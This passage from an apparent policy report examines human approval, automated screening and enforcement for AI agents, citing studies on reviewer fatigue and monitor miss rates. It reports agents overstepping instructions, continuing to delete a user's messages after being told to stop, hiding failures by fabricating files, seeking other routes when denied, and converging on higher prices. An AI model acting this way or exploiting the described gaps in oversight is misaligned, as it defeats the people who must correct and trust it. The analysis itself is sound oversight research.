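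It is better to certify the parts of the system that stay the same when the agent is updated. If the payment system refuses to send more than $100 without an employee's password, a certifier can check that limit once, and it will hold for every later version of the agent. The shop would also need a daily limit, because customers could split a large claim into smaller ones. Limits like these work for payments, but no simple limit can enforce a duty such as acting in the user's interest. Under Warner's bill, the provider has the same duties whichever version is running, but the FTC may learn of a bad version only after it has harmed somebody.

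Reviewing every agent would also take a large staff. If 200,000 businesses each submitted one agent and a reviewer spent two days on each, a single round would take about 1,800 people a full year. Repeating the review for weekly updates would be unworkable. Self-attestation and private certifiers would relieve the government of most of the work, but a company's promise is weak evidence, and certifiers need methods that work. Goodman argues that nobody can yet produce a reliable record of why an agent acted as it did. Even an honest certifier could struggle to tell an agent that misjudged what a customer wanted from one that steered the customer towards its provider's products. She does not think this rules out certification, because a legal requirement can push people to develop auditing methods if the government supports the work.

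Goodman also doubts that the FTC is independent enough to run the register. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's authority to fire the commissioners of independent agencies, so a president could now press the FTC to deregister a company he dislikes. This worry is greater for licences, because withdrawing one would take the company's product off the market, while a deregistered agent would lose only its guaranteed access to large platforms.

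Licensing only the most powerful models would leave the agency with few to review, since four companies might submit a few dozen models a year. But the agency could know a great deal about the model behind a lamp shop's agent without knowing that the shop had connected the agent to a bank account.

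## Which actions would need a person's approval

An official worried about the lamp shop's bank account could regulate payments instead of the model or the agent. The rule could bar any software, whether a new AI agent or a twenty-year-old accounting program, from sending more than a set sum until a person agreed. It would not need to define a fully autonomous agent.

Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, argues that societies already control powerful people by checking their actions rather than their reasoning. An American doctor can reason unsupervised, but needs a verified patient record, a check for dangerous drug interactions and a valid registration with the Drug Enforcement Administration to prescribe a controlled drug. An agent could likewise plan freely and face a check only when it tried to do something serious.

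The comparison with doctors leaves out that they also train for years and need a licence to practise. Even the registration applies to the doctor rather than the prescription. Rules about actions also work only where somebody has put a check, so an approval step for payments would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face.

### What makes an action consequential

Most proposals use some mixture of four tests, which often give conflicting results: whether anyone can undo the action, how much harm it could do, whether it affects somebody's legal rights, and whether it spends money or exposes private data.

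| Action | Can someone undo it? | Possible harm | Effect on legal rights | Money or private data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Lisbon agent moves a meeting | Yes | Small | None | Neither |
| The Lisbon agent buys a £310 non-refundable ticket | No | Small | Creates a contract | Money |
| The lamp shop's agent refunds $90 | Only if the customer pays it back | Small | None | Money |
| A bank's agent refuses a mortgage | Yes, though the house may have gone by then | Large for the applicant | Close to one, as it closes off credit | No money leaves the bank |
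| A support agent emails the customer list to the wrong company | No | Large | Customers' privacy rights | Private data |

A rule based on spending would require approval for a $90 refund but not for refusing a mortgage. A rule based on legal rights would do the reverse. California already has a similar definition for an inventory of the state's own systems, which covers automated decisions with a "legal or similarly significant effect", including decisions about housing, credit, jobs and health care.

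Reversibility is harder to judge than it sounds. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists permanently deleting data, making payments and sending communications as examples of irreversible actions. Taken literally, that list would require an employee to approve every email the refund agent sends. IMDA also warns that some changes, such as a sale, are hard to reverse because they trigger obligations.

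One of the framework's case studies comes from Dayos, a company that automates office work. Before it let an agent handle its internal IT requests, Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent now resolves about 60% of requests without an engineer. It diagnoses another 30% but needs an engineer's approval to act, and it may not touch the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

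Dayos includes requests for access to systems in its lowest tier, where it says every action is reversible and so mistakes cause no lasting damage. But if the agent gives the wrong person access, that person will still know what they read after an engineer revokes it.

Copying the question about realistic review into law would also be risky. Whether a person can keep up with an agent does not depend on how serious its actions are, so a regulator could end up exempting the fastest and most numerous actions. Dayos avoids this problem by keeping the agent away from the most serious requests.

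### Before, after or on a warning

The strictest common design makes the agent wait for a person's approval before it acts. IMDA suggests that the form of approval should depend on the action. A click may be enough to let an agent open a database, while a person checking a complicated plan should be able to edit it, and a high-risk action could require a written justification.

A single click can approve more than one action. CodeBuddy, a coding assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent and another of the framework's case studies, asks before it edits a file, and that permission lasts for the session. Permission to run a command can last permanently for a project or for that command. A developer who approves one command may therefore allow hundreds of later ones that she never sees. She specifically approved only the first, so a law that requires approval has to specify whether standing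 permission counts.

CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands in plain language, for example by telling the user that a backup will not alter the original database. This helps users who cannot read the command, but they are then approving an explanation they cannot independently check.

Review afterwards suits small, reversible actions. Dayos's agent records its reasoning and a confidence score for each routine request, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly, which takes little effort. However, IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not accurately describe what it did, so a reviewer would do better to check which accounts the agent changed than to read its stated reasons.

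In the third design, the agent works alone until something looks wrong and then passes the decision to a person. IMDA's examples of warning signs include an agent that opens a database outside its job and one that picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. CodeBuddy asks for approval again when a command the user has already allowed looks suspicious, such as a request for a web page with an added instruction to write a file. This design takes up the least of people's time, but somebody has to think of the warning signs in advance, and it can miss fraud that looks normal, such as a polite customer deceiving the refund agent with a plausible story.

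### What the rules require

Laws and official guidance demand a person's approval less often than their descriptions suggest.

| Rule | What a person must approve | Who approves | What counts as approval | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No specific action, except those based on remote biometric identification | At least two competent, trained people with authority | Each separately verifies and confirms the match | Enacted; applies from December 2027 |
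| California's SB 947 | Discipline or dismissal that rests mainly on an automated system | A person the employer directs to do it | Corroborating the decision with data or other evidence | Enacted; applies from 1 July 2027 |
| US Senate committee's defence bill, on force | No specific action | Commanders and operators | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Committee draft, June 2026 |
| The same bill, on nuclear weapons | The decision to launch or detonate | A person, since AI may not decide | Making the decision | Committee draft, June 2026 |
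| Singapore's framework | High-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and any the user chooses | Trained people who know the field | Approving, rejecting or editing | Guidance |

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires human oversight, which is broader than approval, for high-risk systems. These include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

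Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require an agent to wait for a person's approval. A bank's agent could reject 500 loan applications a day without anyone approving each decision and still comply, provided that trained employees could monitor, overrule and stop it. Other laws might forbid this.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. Police, migration, border and asylum work are some of the most obvious uses of the technology, but the requirement does not apply to them where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

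The EU originally meant these duties to start on 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note from the law firm Cuatrecasas. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028. It is still unclear how officials will test compliance. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists, but not that anyone would press it in time. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to expensive experiments that test whether the oversight works.

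California's law comes closer to requiring approval. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, claimed in the press release *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) that it would be the first such law in the country. An employer may not discipline or dismiss someone based solely on an automated system's output. An employer that relies "primarily" on the system must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If that person cannot do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output.

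California's No Robo Bosses Act lets the reviewer corroborate the decision with the data that the system itself used "or" with other information, such as personnel files and witness interviews, according to the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), written for employers, gives the same interpretation. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) overstated the requirement when it reported that the reviewer must supply evidence of their own.

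The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis of the bill's June draft, describes a company whose cameras in delivery vans penalised drivers when other cars cut them off. If a system like that recommended a dismissal, a reviewer who checked only its log would find the hard braking recorded there and miss the mistake. To catch it, the reviewer would have to watch the footage or ask the driver. The June draft would have required an "independent investigation", but the legislature later dropped that requirement.

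Other changes also narrowed the law. The June draft covered independent contractors and "deactivation" (when a delivery app cuts off a driver's account), but the final duties protect employees facing discipline or dismissal. The law doesn't define "primarily", so an employer could say that the system's score was only one factor among several and skip the corroboration, although it would have to prove that claim in a legal challenge. The employee receives a notice that a person reviewed the decision and can ask for a description of the data behind it. Only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, with a penalty of $500 per violation alongside other remedies.

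A Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but nobody has defined it clearly. The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make it more specific in its draft of the 2027 defence bill, finished on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, switch to manual control and see its monitoring data. The military would keep records of how the weapon selected its targets. The draft also tells the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of such technology and, as described, does not require a person to approve each strike.

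The draft is much stricter about nuclear weapons and would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate one. It would not forbid AI from helping to choose targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to ban in a separate bill. A person could therefore make the final decision about a target list that AI had drawn up. All these clauses will bind the Pentagon only if they are in the final Act.

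Singapore's framework covers the widest range of actions but has the least force, because it is guidance and each organisation decides where to put its own checkpoints. IMDA released it in January 2026, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. It is stricter than the laws in one respect: IMDA wants an agent's action refused by default when the agent cannot reach a supervisor or attempts something that no policy covers. IMDA also prefers checks enforced by software to instructions in the prompt, which an agent may forget.

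### Proof instead of a click

Salfeld-Nebgen proposes that signed evidence, not a person's click, should unlock a serious action. His examples are releasing software and prescribing medicine, but the procedure would work like this for a $270 refund at the lamp shop:

1. The agent tells a central program, the hub, that it wants to make the refund. The hub gives the request a random identifier and lists the evidence it needs.
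2. The agent collects the evidence. The delivery company confirms that the parcel came back, the order system confirms the price, and the payment company confirms that nobody has refunded this order already. Each signs its answer with its own secret key and includes the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, then applies fixed rules. If anything is missing, it refuses.
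4. If everything is in order, the hub pays the customer or gives the agent permission for that payment only. It records the decision in a log that reveals any later tampering.

The agent gathers the evidence but cannot forge it, because it does not have the keys, and cannot reuse it for another refund, because the identifier would not match. This is an advantage over an approval screen, where an employee may see only the agent's claim that the lamp was returned. The evidence would also reveal when a customer had split one claim into three, if the payment company reported every refund on the order.

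People still have a role in the scheme. In the software example, the hub releases a new version only if it has passed its tests, has no serious known security flaws and has at least two code-review approvals. If people do the reviewing, their judgement becomes one of the signed facts, and the agent cannot make it up.

The evidence can be genuine and still mislead. If the customer returns a box with a brick in it, the delivery company will truthfully confirm that the parcel arrived. Salfeld-Nebgen accepts that the hub verifies who signed a statement, not whether it is true. He also leaves each organisation to decide which actions need evidence, so the scheme cannot replace tests for whether an action is consequential. Several outside checks for every action would be too slow and expensive for routine work. He has built only a proof of concept.

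The scheme suits decisions that depend on facts alone, but fits poorly when someone must weigh those facts. Time clock records can prove that a warehouse worker was late nine times, but no database can establish that she deserves to lose her job. SB 947 tries to leave that judgment to a person.

### Small steps that add up

Suppose ten lamp shops let agents set their prices, and each agent adds 1% whenever it sees the others do so. After 20 rounds, a $100 lamp costs $122. Each increase is small and a shop can undo it in seconds, so it passes every test in the table. IMDA lists this as a risk when agents belong to different organisations, because they could converge on higher prices without anyone telling them to collude.

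A threshold for the total would help in some cases. If a shop required approval once a price had risen 10% in a month, its agent would have to ask at the tenth increase. But the owner would see that every competitor charges the same and that profits are up, and would probably say yes. Approval protects people poorly when the approver gains from harm to others.

Evidence does not solve this either. Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that an agent could split a harmful goal into legitimate steps and get each one authorised, just as a doctor can follow every procedure and still prescribe for an illegitimate purpose. He suggests that people review unusual patterns. A cap on how many actions an agent can take unaided, like Osogami's, would at least force a pause, but the person who steps in would need to see the whole sequence, not just the last action. Cumulative limits are also easier to set for money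 than for information, because several harmless facts about a customer can together reveal something private.

### Harm that shows up later

An agent misreads the lamp shop's stock of 400 as 40 and updates the record. Changing one number in an internal table does little harm by itself. A week later, a purchasing agent sees the low figure and asks to order 360 more lamps. An employee checks the record, which shows 40 in stock, and approves the order. IMDA gives a similar example of an invented inventory figure that leads to bad orders.

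If a regulator classified each action by the worst thing it might lead to, almost every change to a shared database would need approval. It seems more practical to require approval for the order and show the employee where the stock figure came from. Companies can also keep more actions reversible for longer, for example by holding deleted files for 30 days or choosing suppliers that accept cancellations, though this doesn't help with leaked data.

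Facts can change after a check has been done correctly. For example, researchers might discover a dangerous drug interaction an hour after a doctor's agent has obtained clearance. The expiry times in Salfeld-Nebgen's scheme limit this risk by making the agent collect fresh evidence, but once the patient has taken the drug, only a later review can help.

### No time to ask

Blocking an agent's action until a person approves it makes sense when the danger is the agent's own mistake, but it can delay an urgent response. For example, an agent guarding a company's network might notice an intruder copying customer records at night. It could disconnect the server in a second, which would also take down the company's website. If it had to wake an engineer and wait 15 minutes for an answer, the intruder could keep copying records.

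The company could settle this in advance. During working hours, a manager could authorise the agent to disconnect servers for up to an hour in an attack, and forbid it to delete anything or strike back. An engineer would review each use the next morning. This is standing permission, like CodeBuddy's, but it is easier to defend because it covers one action that an engineer can reverse. The Senate committee's wording on force seems to allow something similar, since a crew able to supervise and interrupt a defensive system would not have to approve each shot at an incoming missile.

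The proposed ban on AI nuclear launch decisions makes no exception for emergencies, which seems right given the false alarm of 1980. Ordinary agents can face false emergencies too, because a hijacker who knows an agent may skip approval in an emergency has a reason to fake one. The signal that lifts the approval requirement should therefore come from a separate monitoring system that the agent cannot control.

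## Whether human approval gives real control

Human approval gives real control only if the person who receives a request can understand it, has time to judge it and will sometimes refuse. If any of these conditions fails, the agent still waits for approval but then does what it would have done without it. Automation bias and approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from having to approve many actions, make such failures likely.

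### What a request is worth

It makes sense to ask for approval when:

*chance of harm × loss × share of harmful actions caught > cost of asking*

Suppose an agent maintains a company's customer database, and one change in 1,000 causes $50,000 in damage. Without human approval, each change costs the company $50 on average. If an engineer reviews every change and catches half the harmful ones, each review saves an average of $25, well above the $2 cost of her time and the delay. If fatigue cuts the share she catches to 2%, each review saves only $1, less than it costs. She has to catch at least 4% for the reviews to cover their cost.

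When deciding which actions need human approval, a legislator can estimate how likely each action is to cause a loss and how large that loss would be. But the share of harmful requests caught depends on the reviewer, the screen she reads and how many requests she has already answered that day.

The formula leaves out the harm from wrongly refusing harmless actions and the value of having someone to hold responsible afterwards. Under the formula, human approval can also be worth paying for without giving real control. If the loss were $5 million, catching 2% of harmful changes would be worth $100 a request, but the other 98% would still go ahead.

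### Understanding the request

Coding agents often ask for approval by showing the user a command, which may reveal little about what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases the prompt did not tell the user what the command would do to their files. One agent asked to run a setup script, a request that looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. Because the paper covers only incidents, it can't show how often a prompt prevented one.

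A clearer description of the command would help, but sometimes the person approving it needs information about something outside the command. An engineer asked to approve deleting some original files cannot tell from the request that another run deleted the backups the day before. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) treats this as a new problem that adds to an old one. Earlier research found that few people read or understand the permission screens they see when installing software, and that they tend to accept any consent box that looks familiar.

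Plain language and a familiar task seem to make it easier to judge an agent's actions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven went beyond the tasks, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action blocked an average of 59.6% of those seven.

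The participants' answers varied a lot with the action. Only 4 of the 34 refused to let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, while 27 refused a public post saying the user was travelling. Some of the approvals may have been sensible, because a traveller might be glad of the call. Yan counted anything outside the original request as overreach, and the participants had no real money or messages at stake. Even so, they approved about two in five unrequested actions in a session that lasted only about 11 minutes and described every action in everyday words.

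### Time to judge it

Yan's participants spent an average of 142 seconds on their 18 requests, or about eight seconds each. Eight seconds may be enough to decide about a lounge pass, but not to read a script. If a proper check takes two minutes, an engineer who gets 100 requests a day would spend three hours and twenty minutes checking them.

Few people will carefully review every action an agent asks them to approve. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when rushed. A developer who sees a user approve the same kind of action fifty times might conclude that the user trusts the agent with it, but the user may be skipping review to meet a deadline.

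Human checks also seem to become less common as tasks get harder. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls by customers' agents on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic's explanation is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users, who grant agents more independence, may also bring harder tasks. The figures rely on Claude's classification of the calls, and Anthropic cannot see any checks its customers make elsewhere.

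### Whether people refuse

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier count found 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Testing whether users are paying attention requires inserting a request they should refuse.

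Anthropic tested whether people would refuse dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid testers hired through a research company for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also ran the same commands through an automated check, which blocked 937 of them.

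| Who checks | Share of dangerous commands caught | Value per request in the $50,000 example |
|---|---|---|
| Testers early in a session | About 17% | $8.50 |
| Testers overall | 13.6% | $6.80 |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | About 5% | $2.50 |
| Automated check | 89% | $44.50 |

If the engineer in the example did as well as the testers, asking her would still be worth $2, though barely by the end of a long session. Preventing fatigue alone would leave most of the failures in place, because more than four in five testers who saw the dangerous command early approved it, before they had much reason to be tired. They may not have understood the command, or they may not have cared, since they were in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose.

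Anthropic had a commercial reason to want this result, because it was about to make the automated check the default for most subscribers. The experiment is still the most direct evidence here, since it measures how reviewers respond to a harmful request instead of how often they approve requests.

Many users have turned off at least some permission prompts. By June 2026, 62% had either used the mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. In Anthropic's earlier data, people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%.

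The same data contains the best evidence on the other side. Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users supervise differently, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. It argues that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, without approving every action.

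That is probably true of much coding work, where a mistake is often easy to reverse. But users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Neither reason is evidence that users are mainly catching dangerous actions. Interrupting also doesn't help once a payment has gone through.

Denying an agent's request may not prevent what the user objected to. Agents generally look for another way to reach the same goal, and participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* could find this overreaching if they had objected to the purpose rather than the particular command. Yan describes a worse case, in which a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox and continued after she told it to stop. No software outside the model enforced her instruction.

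### Supervision that wears out the supervisor

The evidence so far is about people who supervise badly on a given day. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that they get worse at it over time, because supervising agents erodes the abilities that supervision needs. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

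1. Agents can take costly or irreversible actions that nobody foresaw in testing, so people have to supervise them while they work.
2. Good supervision takes attention, an up-to-date picture of what the agent is doing, and enough skill to judge the work.
3. People who hand the work to an agent get less practice at all of these.
4. So they are least able to step in when they are most needed, which is when a capable agent fails in a rare and unfamiliar way.
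5. If developers then treat approvals as a sign of success, training may produce agents that are good at winning approval from tired people.

The first step is fairly secure, because developers design agents to find their own way through a task, so nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that models now more often tell tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

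To control an agent by approving its actions, a person has to judge each one as an expert would, remember what the agent has already done and foresee what might follow, all while doing their own work. Few interfaces help with this. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found that developers who supervise coding agents resort to shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. These shortcuts are evidence of weak supervision, but they don't show that the same people used to supervise better.

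The third and fourth steps go back to *Ironies of automation*, a 1983 paper in which Lisanne Bainbridge argues that the more an automated system can do, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues report no experiments in their position paper, so this part of their case depends on the studies they cite.

In one of the most relevant studies, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for loss of skill among doctors at several centres after exposure to AI in colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. Colonoscopy resembles an approver's job because both involve watching a long stream of mostly normal material for rare problems. But the study was observational, and without random assignment to AI it is hard to rule out that something else changed at the same time. The doctors were also using AI to help them look, whereas an approver judges actions that an agent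 proposes.

Other evidence is less direct or weaker. One study recorded reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which tells us little about whether they would notice a harmful payment. The accounts from people who find supervising agents numbing include a personal blog and an anonymous Reddit post. Testing the claim properly would require following the same reviewers for months, planting harmful requests among the real ones and checking whether the reviewers caught fewer over time. Mitchell and colleagues cite no such study of people who supervise agents.

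There is good evidence that people supervise agents badly. It is plausible but unproven that supervising makes them worse at it, and any such loss of skill would probably matter more in some jobs than others. An employee at the lamp shop needs very little skill to judge a refund and will probably keep it, but an engineer who has not written code for a year may no longer recognise a command that would wipe a server.

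Fatigue and loss of skill also need different remedies. The testers' decline from 17% to 5% happened within a session, so a break might undo it, but a break will not restore a skill that has faded over a year.

The fifth step is largely speculative. Mitchell and colleagues point to experiments in which agents that could not complete a task hid their failure, for example by fabricating files. An agent that could predict what its supervisor never inspects could hide its failures there. It would not need the planning ability that worries Cohen and colleagues, only training that rewarded it when the user approved. Developers commonly use human feedback in training, but Mitchell and colleagues do not show that any agent has learned to exploit tired approvers.

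They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns something to read, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a plan that is still changing. They also say that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. Anthropic's figures on interruptions give the objection some support, since experienced users do seem to have found a different way of supervising, but nobody has shown that it catches more harm.

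In a 2025 paper with other co-authors, Mitchell and Ghosh preferred semi-autonomous agents because people keep some control over them. Part of that advantage is lost if those people become steadily worse at exercising control. Mitchell and Ghosh do not conclude that approval is pointless, but they want developers and employers to treat the supervisor's attention and skill as seriously as the agent's abilities.

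### What oversight laws take for granted

Ben Green made a related criticism of government policy in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), before AI agents were in wide use. He argued that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies do harm, because a person's presence makes a faulty system look acceptable and lets the agency that bought it, or the company that sold it, avoid responsibility. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt a system.

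His criticism fits the newer laws fairly well. The EU's Article 14 calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but knowing about a bias does not remove it. California's SB 947 lets a reviewer rely on the automated system's own data. Mitchell and colleagues likewise complain that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but include little about whether they can realistically do it for each decision.

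A legislator could follow Green's suggestion by requiring employers to show that their reviewers catch some minimum share of harmful requests. Mitchell and colleagues describe a way to measure this. Airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of threats into X-rays, and a company could plant bad requests among an agent's real ones in the same way. If one request in 50 were planted, a reviewer who handled 100 a day would see 40 planted requests in four working weeks. If she caught 20 of them, the company could be fairly confident that her true catch rate was between about 35% and 65%.

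Planted requests might also keep reviewers alert, because reviewers would no longer go weeks without seeing anything wrong. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that employers could use the results to punish staff, and that reviewers might learn to spot the planted requests instead of the real dangers.

### Fewer and better-chosen requests

The most popular remedy is to stop asking people to approve trivial actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a three-stage "approval gate" that blocks an agent's dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. Dayos handles its IT requests in much the same way.

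Requiring approval only for high-stakes actions makes sense if reviewers' attention really does run out. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a day. Ten of them each carry a one-in-1,000 chance of a $50,000 loss, and the other 90 each carry the same chance of a $100 loss. A reviewer who sees only the ten and catches half the harmful ones saves $250 a day on average, at a cost of $20. If she has to review all 100 and the extra work lowers her catch rate to 5%, she saves about $25 a day at a cost of $200.

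Huang and Zhou do not test the design on users, and evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests, which suggests that people engage more with a few large decisions than with many small ones. But in some of those cases, users may simply have preferred a different approach rather than noticed a danger.

In Yan's third group, fewer prompts did not by themselves make people more careful. These 35 participants set standing rules in advance for actions such as spending money or deleting files, choosing whether the assistant could always do them, never do them, or do them only after asking. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the participants blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided on every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they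 still had to make most decisions, and they approved 133 of the 199 overreaching requests they saw. The reason is unclear, but they may have felt that they had already done the hard part by writing the rules.

### Deliberate friction

Some designers want to make approving harder. A reviewer might have to write down her own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what would have to be true for the approval to be right. At the lamp shop, an employee could read the customer's complaint and enter the refund she thinks fair before the screen shows the agent's figure, so that the figure couldn't anchor her judgement.

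Mitchell and colleagues base this on research into people who make decisions with advice from AI, including a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that such techniques can reduce overreliance. However, users may dislike the prompts and may turn them off if they can. The research also studied people receiving advice, not people approving an agent's actions over long sessions.

Friction also raises the cost of each approval request. If it raised the cost in the database example from $2 to $6, the engineer would have to catch at least 12% of harmful changes to justify the request. If it also raised her catch rate from 5% to 20%, each request would bring a net gain of $4 instead of 50 cents. For routine actions, where the expected loss may be a few cents, no plausible improvement in the catch rate would justify the extra time.

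### Rotating reviewers

A company could limit how long anyone reviews an agent's work, to prevent fatigue, or move people between reviewing the work and doing it themselves, to preserve their skill. Mitchell and colleagues draw on laboratory research into vigilance, studies of people who supervise unmanned vehicles, and the rules that limit pilots' hours. They cite no trial of either measure with people who approve agents' actions.

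Anthropic's experiment gives a rough upper limit on what breaks could achieve. If rest fully restored a tired tester, the catch rate would rise from about 5% back to about 17%, which is worth an extra $6 per request in the example. The rested tester would still approve about five out of six dangerous commands. Handovers could also cancel some of the benefit, because a replacement wouldn't know what the agent had been doing for the past three hours. Small firms like the lamp shop may have no one to rotate.

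### Automated screening

Automated screening has the strongest reported results, but most of them come from a company that sells it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a second model that checks an agent's riskier actions before they happen. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that these can't influence its decision. A quick first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower second pass then reasons about whether the user authorised them.

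On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's own staff, the check wrongly blocked 0.4%. It missed about nine of 52 real cases (17%) in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be from 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, asking an agent to clean up a piece of code does not mean agreeing to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic warns that the check is no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

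Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested the check by attacking it with synthetic examples. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it in response. In real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated screening. That comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have picked manual approval for their most delicate work.

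A person who reviews whatever the automated check allows may add very little. In the experiment, the check let through 116 dangerous commands, and the testers had refused only six of them. At that rate, the second review in the database example is worth about 28 cents a request, far below its cost of $2. A careful expert would presumably do better than a paid tester, so expert review could still be worth its cost for the most serious actions.

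What happens after the check flags an action matters just as much. In one of Yan's groups, a model reviewed the assistant's 18 actions and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants approved 46% of those seven. If the model had blocked all ten instead, it would have prevented the overreach, but the assistant would have completed only 8 of its 11 required actions. Participants were therefore needed to separate the three legitimate actions from the seven others, and they did so only moderately well.

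A law that requires human approval also rules out relying on automated screening alone, even where software catches more dangerous actions than a person would. Legislators could allow a combination in which software blocks clearly dangerous actions and a person decides on the few serious ones that remain. The software would need its own safeguards. Anthropic's automated check, for example, is a version of Claude and may miss the same dangers as the agent it supervises.

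## Whether the rules could be enforced

An employee who approves an agent's requests without reading them has complied with most approval rules, and no official could easily tell. Bans and licences have similar problems. Four questions help to judge how far officials could enforce a rule on AI agents:

- Who must obey it? Officials can watch five companies more easily than five million people.
- What can an inspector observe? The number of chips in a data centre is visible, but an employee's attention is not.
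- What evidence remains afterwards? Records and complaints let officials punish a breach that nobody saw at the time.
- What does evasion cost? If a user can avoid a rule by changing a setting, it mostly binds people who would have behaved well anyway.

These questions assume that officials know what the rule covers, which several definitions of a fully autonomous agent leave in doubt.

### Frontier laboratories

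Frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most powerful models, are few and have substantial assets and well-known locations.

The easiest ban to enforce against an AI company is one that limits training. An inspector can count the company's chips, check how much electricity they use and compare both with its records. A ban on a behaviour such as self-improvement is much harder to enforce because the same researchers use the same computers for permitted and forbidden work.

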